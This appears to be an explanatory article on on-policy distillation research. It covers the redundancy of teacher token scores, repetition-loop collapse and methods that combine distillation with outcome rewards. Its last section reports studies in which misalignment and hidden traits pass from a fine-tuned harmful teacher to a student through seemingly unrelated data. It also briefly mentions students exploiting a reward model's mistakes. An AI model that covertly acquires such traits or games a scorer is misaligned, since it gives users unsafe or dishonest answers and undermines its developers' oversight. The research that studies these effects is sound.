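The teacher's scores on two tokens can each be informative and still teach the student the same thing. Yao, Dou and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation*, tested for this redundancy by training a 1.5-billion-parameter student on the openings of 64 fixed rollouts of one mathematics problem. Lengthening the openings from 128 to 1,024 tokens helped, but extending them to 7,168 added very little.

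The teacher's scores on later tokens might be less useful, or they might duplicate what the student learns from earlier ones. To find out which, Yao and colleagues divided the first 4,096 tokens into four blocks and trained a separate student on each block. They then measured how far each student had closed the gap between its log-probabilities and the teacher's, including on the three blocks it hadn't trained on.

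| Trained on | Gap closed, tokens 1–1,024 | 1,025–2,048 | 2,049–3,072 | 3,073–4,096 | Competition accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens 1–1,024 | 92.7% | 63.9% | 53.5% | 46.5% | 56.5% |
| Tokens 1,025–2,048 | 66.8% | 92.2% | 65.3% | 59.9% | 54.4% |
| Tokens 2,049–3,072 | 60.5% | 70.4% | 92.0% | 65.8% | 55.4% |
| Tokens 3,073–4,096 | 54.2% | 66.1% | 67.2% | 91.7% | 52.6% |

The student learned the last block almost as thoroughly as the first, so late tokens also contain something to learn. Training on any one block also closed roughly half to two-thirds of the gap on the other blocks. Much of what the student learns from the scores is therefore common to the whole rollout.

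Gradient measurements support the same conclusion. Yao and colleagues computed a separate gradient for each of 32 blocks of 128 tokens, using rollouts of many different problems. They compared the gradients by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Unrelated gradients would be close to perpendicular, because the model has so many parameters. The average similarity between blocks was 0.526 for mathematics and 0.680 for code. If the 32 gradients were equally long, a similarity of 0.526 would mean that one block's gradient has, on average, a similarity of 0.74 to the gradient of all 4,096 tokens. About 3 per cent of the tokens would then give most of the direction of the update, at least at the start of training, when Yao and colleagues measured the gradients.

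They also subtracted the average gradient from each block's gradient to see what was specific to that position. For the first 128 tokens, the remainders from two separate halves of the rollouts had a similarity of 0.787. Beyond 1,024 tokens, the similarity fell to 0.071, so the remainder for later tokens depends almost entirely on the particular rollout. This measurement can't show whether that remainder is noise or real corrections to errors that only that rollout contains.

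### Training on a single problem

If the teacher's scores repeat each other within a rollout and across problems, a student shouldn't need many problems. The best-known evidence comes from Thinking Machines, which trained a student on a single limit calculation. The student roughly matched its teacher after 20 updates of 256 rollouts each. The company notes that repeating one problem in reinforcement learning often leads a model to memorise the answer. In distillation, the student has to match the teacher's whole distribution, so memorising the answer isn't enough.

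Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II*, studied this more systematically with a 1.5-billion-parameter student and a teacher of the same size. After 300 updates, the student trained on one problem averaged 68.5 per cent on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 69.8 for a student trained on 17,000 problems. After 1,000 updates, the scores were 68.4 and 72.1. One problem was nearly enough at first, but only the student with more problems kept improving. In *What Matters in On-Policy Distillation?* (2026), accuracy in single-problem runs also rose for about 300 updates and then held steady up to 2,000.

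The choice of problem mattered little. Training on a problem the student never solved worked as well as training on one it always solved, although reinforcement learning would have had no correct answers to reward on the first. Fu, He and colleagues then replaced the problem with an empty message, followed by the marker that opens the student's reasoning, and scored whatever the student wrote. The result was within about a point of training on real problems. Training on general chat requests, only 0.17 per cent of which were about mathematics, did similarly well.

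Their explanation is that the teacher scores situations, and one problem leads the student into many of them. They grouped the prefixes that full training visits into 200 clusters by the teacher's internal representation of each. Rollouts of one problem reached 71.5 per cent of the clusters. Sixteen dissimilar problems reached 98.9 per cent and matched the accuracy of full training, while sixteen similar ones did clearly worse. The measure is crude because a cluster counts as reached after a single visit. In another test, they kept one problem and varied only the number of distinct rollouts from 1 to 64, repeating them to fill each batch. Accuracy rose at every step, so the scores are not interchangeable, even though they overlap heavily.

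These results probably depend on how similar the teacher is to the student. A teacher of the same size and family has mostly learned a general way of working, which the student can learn from any prompt. A teacher with knowledge the student lacks could pass on little of it through rollouts of a limit calculation.

### Branching tokens, errors and style

Sparse scores may also work because a few tokens determine how a solution proceeds. At these branching tokens, the student is uncertain and its choice shapes what follows, as with "wait" after "Yes,". The teacher's penalties in the ice-cube example fell on tokens of this sort.

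Branching tokens may well be valuable, but a student can do without most of them. Xu and colleagues came close to testing this directly. They ranked tokens by the teacher's disagreement multiplied by the student's confidence, and trained only on the top 10 per cent or fewer. These are tokens where the student was confident but the teacher disagreed, such as an arithmetic slip. The Qwen3 student scored 76.1 per cent on MATH-500, against 76.7 with all tokens, and the other two students also came within a point of full training. On a travel-planning benchmark, training on the most overconfident 20 per cent of tokens did slightly better than training on all of them, at 12.6 against 11.7 per cent with one teacher and 13.6 against 12.8 with another.

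Liu, Xu and colleagues also tried keeping only the highest-scoring token in each rollout, only the lowest-scoring token, or just those two. The figures are average accuracies on three mathematics competitions.

| Student and teacher | Before training | All tokens | One random | Highest | Lowest | Highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B from 30B | 8.7 | 27.5 | 15.6 | 29.0 | 26.8 | 28.9 |
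| 4B from 4B | 6.1 | 16.1 | 10.8 | 16.4 | 14.3 | 15.4 |
| 8B from 4B | 19.3 | 47.5 | 29.9 | 48.1 | 42.8 | 49.3 |

In all nine pairs, at least one sparse variant matched or beat full training. This result is weaker than it sounds, because there were six variants to pick from and the best one differed between pairs. The leads in the table are also under two points on about 90 problems. Still, one well-chosen token clearly did far better than one random token, and about as well as thousands of tokens.

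They then looked at these tokens during the first 20 updates of one run. The highest-scoring tokens often had a clear role in the reasoning, such as "Wait", "Therefore" or a particular number. The lowest-scoring tokens were mostly correct notation, line breaks or ordinary words that the teacher would have written differently. Only a few were real mistakes, such as giving 272 as the least common multiple of 15 and 16. The strongest penalties thus fell mainly on style, yet training on those penalties alone worked well. This may be because the teacher's style goes together with its way of reasoning, so pushing the student towards the style also brings some of the reasoning. The experiment can't settle this, because it had no separate training runs for the penalties on real mistakes and the penalties on style.

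Some large scores seem to be noise. A token gets a score of +2.3 if the student gives it a probability of 0.0001 and the teacher 0.001, but also if they give it 0.08 and 0.8. When Zhao, Xin and colleagues kept only the 10 per cent of tokens with the largest scores, positive or negative, their smallest student reached only 25.6 per cent on MATH-500. Tokens to which both models gave a probability of 1 per cent or less made up a fifth of the selection and half of its total score. Replacing these with the tokens that had the next-largest scores raised accuracy to 38.4 per cent. Replacing the same number of tokens at random helped less, so the improbable tokens themselves were lowering the student's accuracy.

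Their method, DIAL-OPD, ranks tokens by a blend of relative and absolute disagreement:

$$|A_t|^{1-\beta}\,\big|T(y_t \mid c_t) - S(y_t \mid c_t)\big|^{\beta}$$

When $\beta = 0$, only the log-ratio affects the ranking. When $\beta = 0.5$, the improbable token in the example has a ranking score 28 times lower than the probable one. Training on 40 per cent of tokens, selected this way, beat training on all of them by up to 5.25 points, averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks.

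The usefulness of a teacher's score also depends on whether the rollout reached the right answer. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, estimated the update that would most increase the student's chance of success at each point and compared it with the teacher's. The two agreed much better in rollouts that ended in a wrong answer. In correct ones, where there was less to fix, the teacher's scores tended to be noisy. When the teacher and student divide text into different tokens, some positions can't be compared properly. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation*, found that scoring only the positions that line up exactly can work better than extending the comparison to more positions.

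### What N times more feedback can mean

A standard formula from sampling theory shows how repetition reduces the value of many scores. If the contributions of any two tokens to an update have correlation $c$, then averaging $N$ of them removes only as much noise as averaging this many independent ones:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)c}$$

Suppose $c$ is 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration. A thousand scores are then equivalent to about 9.9 independent ones, and ten thousand to about 10.0. Nobody has measured $c$ directly for token scores, and real correlations vary from token to token. But an effective number of scores in the tens would fit the 7- to 10-fold reduction in updates that Thinking Machines measured much better than a token count in the thousands. It would also explain why different selections of tokens all work, because each would recover most of the same shared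 direction.

More scores don't remove the need for many updates, either. Fu, He and colleagues found that the average gap between the student's and teacher's log-probabilities shrank by 78 to 84 per cent between updates 30 and 300, whether the student trained on 1, 4, 16 or 17,000 problems. In every case, each update closed a smaller share of the remaining gap than the one before. Even with 64 frozen rollouts, the student kept improving for about 200 updates. The limit seems to be how fast the student can learn from the feedback, but the reason is unknown.

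Masking tokens saves less compute than one might expect from these percentages. The student still has to write the whole rollout, and the teacher has to read it, because each token's score depends on all the text before it. Choosing tokens by disagreement also requires scoring them first. If the tokens are chosen at random, the teacher can skip only the text after the last chosen one. Liu, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their one-token method needs as many rollouts as ordinary distillation, and that rollouts take up most of the compute. Masking mainly saves memory, because the student's update no longer needs full-vocabulary outputs at the masked positions. For Xu and colleagues' Qwen3 student, keeping half the tokens cut peak memory from 72 to 38 gigabytes.

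Generating less text does save compute. Yao and colleagues stop every rollout in a batch at a random length limit between 1,024 and 7,168 tokens. In one setting, about 38 per cent of batches can run to the maximum length, so the student still gets feedback on how answers end, which a fixed short limit would prevent. On mathematics, the method was slightly more accurate than ordinary distillation while using about 45 per cent of the compute per update. On code, it remained competitive while using about 60 per cent.

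## When matching the teacher stops improving the student

Masking and shorter rollouts reduce the compute needed for a student to match its teacher, but matching is useful only if it makes the student better. It usually does, but in several experiments from 2026, the student's accuracy dropped or its answers turned into endless repetition even as its divergence from the teacher kept falling.

Thinking Machines gave a reason to expect otherwise when it called reverse KL "unhackable". A student can learn to exploit a trained reward model's mistakes, as students did with step scores, but a low reverse KL always means that the teacher assigns high probability to the student's behaviour.

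### What a low divergence guarantees

The claim is most convincing for whole rollouts. Let $K$ be the reverse KL between the student's and teacher's distributions over complete answers, which is the average sum of the token-level divergences along the student's own text. $K$ is zero only when the student behaves exactly like the teacher, so no odd output can score better than a faithful copy. Values near zero are almost as reassuring. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, the student's and teacher's rates of any behaviour differ by at most

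$$\sqrt{K/2}$$

If $K$ is 0.02, for example, the student can fall into repetition at most 10 percentage points more often than the teacher does.

Real training is unlikely to get that close. With a divergence of only 0.01 per token, a thousand-token answer already has a $K$ of 10, so the bound exceeds 1 and rules nothing out. The average per token is also a poor guide to the total. Suppose one student writes a 1,000-token answer with an average divergence of 0.05, for a total of 50. Another writes 100 tokens at 0.5, then repeats one sentence for 9,900 tokens at 0.0004. Its total is slightly higher, at about 54, but its average is only about one-ninth as large.

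The divergence is so low in the repetitive part because the teacher's scores depend on the student's own text, as in the ice-cube example. Once a sentence has appeared ten times in a row, both models predict that it will appear again.

### Repetition loops

*Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model that learned mathematics from an 8-billion-parameter teacher. Loops appeared in 16.8 per cent of the student's rollouts before training and 48.4 per cent afterwards. One answer repeated "I hope it is correct" 149 times. Another repeated "You are a helpful assistant" until the student's and teacher's top predictions agreed at every position, with a median divergence of 0.0004.

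To measure the effect of repetition itself, they took the repeating text from real loops and built prefixes that repeated it different numbers of times. They then compared the two models' predictions on the same tokens after each prefix. Sixteen repetitions cut the divergence between those predictions 63-fold. The teacher's entropy also fell, meaning it became more certain that the loop would continue.

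A sequence-level update would reward the student directly for moving into such text, through the future agreement bias described earlier. The token-level update gives no credit for later agreement, so the loops must have another cause. It may be partly that the teacher also repeats itself once a loop has started. When Yu and colleagues gave the teacher prefixes from the student's loops and had it choose the most likely token at each step, it continued the loop in 93 per cent of cases. A student that would sometimes have left a loop therefore learns to stay in it, though this doesn't explain as well why loops start.

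On nine mathematics benchmarks, the distilled student averaged 6.9 per cent, the same as before distillation. Its responses averaged 22,400 tokens, and two-thirds had no final answer in the required format. GRPO raised the same student's average to 16.3 per cent.

### One student that improved and one that collapsed

*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares a successful run with a failed one. In the successful run, the teacher was JustRL-1.5B, which other researchers had made by applying reinforcement learning to the student's starting checkpoint. In the failed run, the teacher was Qwen3-4B, and the student was the same 1.7-billion-parameter base model that Yu and colleagues used. The table gives results on three years of AIME problems.

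| | Accuracy | Answers cut off at the length limit | Severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL-1.5B (teacher) | 39.3% | 13.8% | 0% |
| Its student, before | 20.9% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Its student, after | 37.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B (teacher) | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Its student, before | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Its student, after | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The second student's accuracy did rise, but from almost nothing, and nearly all its answers ran on until the limit stopped them.

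Signs of the problem were visible in the students' answers before training. Cui, Yan and colleagues ranked those answers by their average teacher score. With the JustRL teacher, the higher-scoring answers were shorter and more often correct. With Qwen3-4B as the teacher, they were longer and more repetitive, and almost none were correct. In both cases, training then made the high-scoring kind of answer more common. Qwen3-4B almost never writes such long, repetitive text itself, so a developer who tested only the teacher's own answers would have missed the problem. The training loss would not have helped, because it converged smoothly in both runs.

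The comparison doesn't isolate the teacher's effect, because the two runs also used different students, problems and length limits. Teachers of 8 and 30 billion parameters produced a similar failure in the same base model, which suggests the starting student matters at least as much as the teacher. The two papers therefore provide less independent evidence than they seem to. The 9-billion-parameter run by Liu, Li and colleagues, in which nearly every answer reached the length limit, may be another example.

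Even the successful student learned less than its 16-point gain suggests. Cui, Yan and colleagues gave the models 256 attempts at each AIME problem. Wherever only the distilled student had succeeded, they gave the original student up to 1,024 attempts and checked the solutions by hand. They found no problem that only the distilled student could solve. The original had solved 73 problems at least once, and the distilled student solved 65. The distilled student was more reliable, with a higher success rate on 90.6 per cent of the problems the original could already solve. A second teacher, also trained from the student by reinforcement learning, gave similar results, but a teacher with different pre-training might teach the student more.

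### Scores on text the teacher would never write

Repetition is an extreme case of a more general problem, which is that the teacher's scores can be a poor guide to the quality of the student's text. Fu and colleagues found that a teacher can keep giving high probabilities to a student's tokens after the student has begun to restart its reasoning repeatedly or produce meaningless text. They also found more extreme negative scores late in rollouts. They suggest that the student's text moves further from the teacher's as it gets longer, and that a teacher with a very confident prediction can give a huge penalty for a modest difference.

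A larger teacher can make this worse. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) compared the direction of teachers' scores with verifiable rewards on rollouts from a 1.7-billion-parameter student. The two disagreed 30.6 per cent of the time for a 4-billion-parameter teacher, 34.7 per cent for a 30-billion one, and 50.6 per cent for a 235-billion one. The paper attributes the rise to a growing mismatch between how the teacher and student write. Some disagreement is harmless because a failed answer can contain good steps, so the increase with teacher size is more worrying than the disagreement rates themselves.

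In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the best-performing model in the comparison was the least effective teacher. The results depended on whether the teacher's scores separated the student's correct rollouts from its incorrect ones. Cui, Yan and colleagues' ranking measured something similar.

Whether the teacher can solve the training problems seems to matter surprisingly little. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) paired each of two small students with two teachers, one that had been through further post-training and one trained by the same recipe as the student. The post-trained teachers helped even when they could solve none of the training problems, while the same-recipe teachers didn't help even when they solved all of them. With either teacher, problems that both teachers had failed gave slightly larger gains than problems that both had solved.

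The evidence conflicts on whether a student can learn from problems it can't solve. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, trained Qwen3 and Phi-4 students only on competition problems they currently failed. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations, even as the student's divergence from the teacher kept shrinking. The same pipeline raised accuracy by 4.6 points when the training problems were not concentrated on failures. If the configurations were independent, eight declines would happen by chance less than 1 per cent of the time, but they share models and data. Fu, He and colleagues' student, however, learned well from a problem it never solved. The choice of teacher may explain the difference.

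### When the scores point towards a right answer

Armandpour and colleagues computed their ideal update from the student's chance of success after each possible next token. Write $q(v)$ for that chance if the student writes token $v$ and then continues in its own way. The push on each token's logit that would raise the student's success fastest is

$$g(v) = S(v)\,\big(q(v) - \bar q\big), \qquad \bar q = \sum_v S(v)\,q(v)$$

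They used cosine similarity to compare this ideal push with the push from reverse KL. In the earlier example about whether 91 is prime, suppose the student succeeds 10 per cent of the time after "Yes", 90 per cent after "No" and 70 per cent after "Let". The ideal pushes are then −0.19, +0.18 and +0.01, and reverse KL gives −0.72, +0.63 and +0.09. The similarity is almost 1. If the choice were between "four" and "4", which lead to the same answer, the teacher's scores could still be large, but they would not improve accuracy.

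Estimating $q(v)$ took 200 rollouts for each question and at least 45,000 more from selected points. For a 1.7-billion-parameter student on reading-comprehension questions, the average similarity was 0.058 in rollouts that ended in a wrong answer and 0.001 in correct ones. The overall average was only about 0.027, with a standard deviation above 0.8. If every point offered just two possible tokens, an average of 0.027 would mean that the teacher pushed the student in the right direction about 51 per cent of the time. Larger disagreements between teacher and student were only very slightly more likely to be helpful.

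The better results on wrong rollouts don't necessarily contradict Yang, Zhang and colleagues. Armandpour and colleagues measured only points where the choice of token changed the student's chance of success. If the student never solves a problem, that problem has no such points, so the teacher's scores on it can't be connected to the student's success.

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *When to Follow the Teacher*, found a similar balance by changing the text directly. They took 512 answers from a 1.7-billion-parameter student, replaced one token in each with the teacher's most likely token, and let the student finish. Replacing the token where the two models disagreed most corrected 9.6 per cent of the answers and spoiled 9.8 per cent.

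Yet full distillation from the same teacher more than doubled this student's score on the 2024 AIME. In both tests, the student finishes the answer in its usual way, so they can't measure the benefit of reasoning like the teacher throughout. The individual scores may be nearly useless on their own but still improve the student's strategy when combined.

### Hints the student won't have

A self-distillation teacher can use its extra text in ways the student can't. Take the problem (4 + 3) × 6 − 5 again. A teacher given the worked solution may assign 37 a high probability before any arithmetic has appeared, and "wait" a low probability because nothing needs checking. The scores then train the student to state results it hasn't worked out and to skip checks it still needs. The student could also learn to mention a reference solution it was never given.

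There is some evidence that the student checks its work less. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim and colleagues, 2026), cited by Armandpour and colleagues, traces worse reasoning to training that suppresses how the model expresses uncertainty. The model expressed less uncertainty when the extra text was more informative. This harmed performance on unfamiliar problems when the training tasks were varied.

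Self-distillation can also fail because the model can't use the hint. In experiments by Sabbaghi and colleagues, it raised an 8-billion-parameter model's AIME score from 27.5 to 41.7 per cent, but raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's score only from 14.7 to 15.6 per cent. The smaller model got slightly worse on held-out problems like those in its training set.

The form of the hint may matter too. For the 1.7-billion-parameter student, Armandpour and colleagues found that a summary of the solution gave better-aligned scores than the full text (0.050 against 0.028 on reading comprehension). Adding a wrong solution beside the right one lowered alignment on short questions but gave the best alignment on the two hardest of four AIME problems. The confidence intervals overlap widely and none of these comparisons involved training, so the results are only a tentative guide to which hints to try.

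### Clipping, top-k matching and masking

A token's score has no lower limit. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it one in a million, the score is −13.1. In Yu and colleagues' run, the most negative 1 per cent of tokens supplied nearly half of the gradient. Clipping replaces any score below some floor with the floor itself. Yu and colleagues use a smooth version, which replaces a negative score $a$ with

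$$h(a) = 2\,(e^{a/2} - 1)$$

Small scores barely change, while −13.1 becomes −2.0, the lowest possible value.

This doesn't help with good tokens that the student almost never writes. Tokens that the teacher favoured and the student neglected had a median student probability of 0.0002. For these, Yu and colleagues take the teacher's 16 likeliest tokens and train the student to raise their probabilities directly, at the fifth of positions where the student gives them too little. They tested both remedies on the student that had fallen into loops:

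| Training signal | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Every sampled token | 6.9% | 22,400 |
| Only the most mismatched positions | 14.6% | 29,700 |
| Overproduced tokens, with bounded scores | 18.6% | 23,600 |
| Neglected tokens, with top-k matching | 18.3% | 13,900 |
| Both remedies | 20.3% | 7,300 |

Bounding the scores improved accuracy but left the answers very long, so the huge penalties can't have been the main cause of the loops. Top-k matching shortened the answers more. The student scored 7.2 per cent when trained only on the 60 per cent of positions where the models agreed best, which confirms that it learns very little from agreement. When Yu and colleagues used the better-matched JustRL teacher and its student, both remedies together raised the score only from 45.7 per cent with ordinary distillation to 46.7 per cent.

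In Fu and colleagues' tests on the 2024 AIME, top-k matching beat sampled-token distillation only when the student wrote its rollouts with top-p sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens. Without top-p sampling, top-k matching averaged 17.7 per cent over 32 attempts per problem, and sampled-token distillation averaged 20.4. With it, top-k matching rose to 23.6 and sampled-token distillation to 21.6. Excluding unlikely tokens probably keeps the student from writing text where the teacher's scores are unreliable. In the mixed training on mathematics and household tasks described earlier, sampled-token distillation averaged 34.8 per cent on mathematics, against 41.7 for the full recipe.

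A developer can also discard bad rollouts. Cui, Yan and colleagues gave zero weight to every rollout that reached the length limit, which eventually left only about a tenth of them. Average accuracy on four competitions rose from 10.2 to 13.2 per cent with the 4-billion-parameter teacher, but only from 10.4 to 10.9 per cent with the 8-billion-parameter one. Fine-tuning the student first worked better, at 16.4 per cent, partly because the fine-tuned student rarely wrote repetitive answers for the teacher to reinforce and partly because it was stronger to begin with.

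### What an outcome reward adds

All these remedies use the teacher's probabilities as the target, but a method that works for the teacher may not work for the student. Suppose a student solves a problem 60 per cent of the time when it uses algebra and 10 per cent of the time when it uses geometry. It chooses algebra in 80 per cent of its answers, so its pass rate is 50 per cent. The teacher chooses geometry 90 per cent of the time and nearly always succeeds with it. If training moves the student's choice halfway towards the teacher's before the student has learned to do the geometry, its pass rate falls to 32.5 per cent.

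An outcome reward supplies the missing information, because it depends on whether the student's answer was right. It also applies to the whole rollout, so one that loops without reaching an answer gets no reward, however closely the two models' token probabilities match. Thinking Machines left combining teacher scores with outcome rewards to future research.

The obvious way to combine the two signals is to add them. Sabbaghi and colleagues compared KDRL, an existing method that does this, with several alternatives, using a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher. The first column of results is for held-out problems from the training collection, and the others are for competitions.

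| Training | Held-out | AIME 2024 | AMC | HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | 14.7 | 40.1 | 5.8 |
| GRPO | 71.8 | 22.3 | 51.4 | 10.6 |
| Distillation, reverse KL | 72.0 | 32.6 | 61.0 | 14.2 |
| Distillation, forward KL | 73.2 | 32.1 | 61.8 | 16.0 |
| Distillation plus outcome reward (KDRL) | 72.8 | 25.0 | 55.8 | 12.1 |
| Teacher weighted by student success | 78.4 | 35.0 | 65.1 | 15.8 |

Adding the outcome reward to distillation lowered scores on all three competitions. The reward term favours answers that succeed, but the distillation term still pushes the student towards every choice the teacher favours, including geometry in the example. Sabbaghi and colleagues prove that for any fixed balance between the two terms, there are tasks where a small update makes the student worse even though the teacher is better.

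The last row is their own method. It multiplies the teacher's probability for each token by the effect of that token on the student's chance of success, $q(v) - \bar q$. In the example, algebra has an effect of +0.1 and geometry −0.4, so the update moves the student away from geometry for now. For one small, idealised step, they show that forward-KL distillation changes the student's expected success at a position roughly in proportion to the first sum below, and their method in proportion to the second:

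$$\sum_v T(v)\big(q(v)-\bar q\big) \qquad\qquad \sum_v T(v)\big(q(v)-\bar q\big)^2$$

In the example, the first is −0.35 and the second is +0.145. The second can never be negative.

Measuring every $q(v)$ would take far too many rollouts, so the method estimates the whole objective from ordinary graded ones. Let $\tilde R$ be a rollout's reward minus the average reward of the other rollouts for the same problem. At each position, training increases

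$$\tilde R\,\Big[\frac{T(y_t)}{S(y_t)}\log S_\theta(y_t) - \sum_v T(v)\log S_\theta(v)\Big]$$

where $S$ is the student that wrote the rollout and $S_\theta$ is the version in training. After a success, the update reinforces the student's token, more strongly if the teacher also gave it a high probability, and makes the teacher's alternatives less likely. After a failure, it does the opposite. Sabbaghi and colleagues cap the ratio at 4, since a token like "wait" in the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.02, would otherwise count twenty times.

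The method also helped with self-distillation, raising the 1.7-billion-parameter model's AIME score to 35.0 per cent and the 8-billion-parameter model's to 52.1. But it lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's score on a 50-question biology test from 36 to 32 per cent, while ordinary self-distillation raised it to 44. The two- or three-point lead over ordinary distillation on the AIME is also uncertain, because the test has only 30 problems and the methods compared used different sampling settings.

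The method gives up one of distillation's attractions, because, as in GRPO, the student gets no update from a problem when every rollout fails.

It also needs a reward that measures success accurately. For tasks without a checkable answer, developers often use a preference reward from a model trained on people's choices between answers. nrehiew points out that a verifiable reward is often a good proxy for quality, but an imperfect preference model makes the situation messier. A preference model could still penalise an endless loop that the teacher's scores would miss. But it would also bring back the kind of trained, fallible scorer that Thinking Machines contrasted with reverse KL, and the student could learn to exploit its mistakes.

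## Whether unwanted teacher behaviour passes to the student

A teacher's probabilities reflect all its tendencies, not only its skill at the task. A model that solves equations well might also give dangerous medical advice or delete files too readily. To test whether such behaviour passes to a student, researchers deliberately give a teacher an unwanted trait, then use it to train a student on material that seems unrelated to the trait.

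### Traits hidden in numbers

A student can acquire a teacher's trait from training data that show no sign of it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 (published in *Nature* in 2026) and called it subliminal learning. In the main experiment, they instructed a teacher to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on those numbers, without the instruction, and the copy came to prefer owls too. The effect also appeared with code and written-out reasoning. It also occurred with a misaligned teacher, one that gives harmful or dishonest answers, after the researchers filtered out every visible reference to the trait.

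*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers within each answer destroyed the effect, so the trait can't lie only in which numbers the teacher picks. The preference also did not pass between models with different origins, such as from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. If the numbers had contained a message about owls that any model could learn, the Qwen student should have learned it. Subliminal learning therefore seems to need a teacher and student that started from the same parameters.

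On-policy distillation often meets this condition. Specialists, earlier checkpoints and copies with a hint usually come from the student's own base model.

### One small step towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about such pairs. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) summarises it as showing that one small enough step of gradient descent on any teacher output moves the student towards the teacher in parameter space, whatever the text is about.

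A short calculation shows why this should also hold for on-policy distillation. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the student's by a small displacement $\Delta$. The score of a token is then approximately

$$A_t \approx \Delta \cdot \nabla \log S(y_t \mid c_t)$$

The update multiplies each score by the same gradient, so the part of the update that points along $\Delta$ is

$$\Delta \cdot \sum_t A_t \,\nabla \log S(y_t \mid c_t) \approx \sum_t A_t^2$$

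A sum of squares can't be negative, so the update points at least partly towards the teacher unless every score is zero. The displacement includes everything that changed when the teacher diverged from the student, and the formula doesn't separate useful changes, such as skill at algebra, from unwanted ones, such as a preference for owls.

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes the set-up. The network has a second set of outputs that receives no training, although its values change as the shared layers learn to recognise digits. The student trains only to reproduce the teacher's spare outputs on unrelated synthetic images, such as random noise. Its training data contains no digits or labels, but it still picks up some of the teacher's ability to classify digits.

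*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem covers only a single step near the shared starting point, while real distillation takes many steps. A teacher that has moved further from that point gives a clearer signal at first, but the student may recover a smaller share of the change. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) studies longer training in the digit experiment and attributes the transfer to gradient alignment that persists over many steps. A student that moves towards the teacher also doesn't necessarily acquire any particular trait, because the step may be tiny in the direction that produces that trait.

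### A single direction in the activations

The theorem doesn't explain how numbers could teach a preference for owls in particular. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trace most of the effect to a steering vector. This is a fixed list of numbers that, when added to a model's internal activations, shifts its behaviour. They compute the teacher's vector by averaging the difference that the instruction makes over many prompts $x$:

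$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(\text{trait instruction}, x) - h(\text{neutral instruction}, x)\big]$$

Here $h$ is the model's activation just before it starts to answer. A second vector, $v_{\text{student}}$, measures how fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers has shifted the student's activations. The two vectors became closely aligned during training. In a student trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral instruction, the alignment stayed at about 0.1.

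Interventions suggest that the vector causes the transfer. When Blank and colleagues removed it from the teacher's activations while the teacher wrote its numbers, nearly all the transfer disappeared. When they added it to a model given no instruction, students trained on that model's numbers picked up the trait. Cancelling the learned shift in a trained student removed more than half of the trait behaviour, so the vector explains much, but not all, of the effect.

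The theory also helps predict which traits transfer. For four of 16 animals, the vector never made the original model name the animal, and none of those four preferences passed to a student. The theory may also explain why the models must be related, because adding a vector changes a model's number sequences in ways specific to that model. A vector from OLMo, another family of open models, made Qwen's number sequences harder for OLMo to predict.

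Transfer also depends on the training method. Blank and colleagues found it with low-rank adapters, but not when they updated all the weights, in any of the three models they tested. It also occurred with Adam, the usual optimiser, but not with plain gradient descent. The signal along the teacher's vector was weak but consistent, and with plain gradient descent a few parameters with very large gradients outweighed it. These results are compatible with the theorem, which guarantees the sign of the student's movement but not its size. Other researchers have reported transfer with plain gradient descent after more tuning, but Blank and colleagues couldn't reproduce this result.

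### A misaligned teacher that only scores

In these experiments, the teacher wrote the training text. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment still transferred in on-policy distillation, even though the teacher doesn't write the training text there.

Each teacher was a language model fine-tuned on harmful answers to one kind of request, such as medical advice. The student was the same model without that fine-tuning. Askin and colleagues trained students in three ways: by fine-tuning on the teacher's text, by matching the teacher's full next-token distribution on that text, and by on-policy distillation with one teacher log-probability per token. They used the same prompts and number of updates for each method, but tuned the learning rate separately. A language model judged the students' answers, and an answer counted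 as misaligned if it was coherent but clearly unsafe, untruthful or unhelpful.

The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over four combinations of topic and task. The everyday requests were for things like advice or a summary, on many topics.

| | Trained on everyday requests | Trained on mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 6.7 | 6.7 |
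| Fine-tuning on teacher text | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2 | 24.5 |
| Matching full distributions | 71.5 | 31.8 |
| Teacher | 83.3 | 83.3 |

Having the student write its own text did not protect it from picking up the teacher's misalignment. On everyday requests, on-policy distillation closed 79 per cent of the gap between the student and the misaligned teacher, while fine-tuning closed 66 per cent.

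The student may have become misaligned because it occasionally wrote something harmful and the teacher reinforced it. To test this, Askin and colleagues removed misaligned rollouts before each update, keeping 80 to 85 per cent of all rollouts. After three passes through the data, the student was as misaligned as one trained without the filter.

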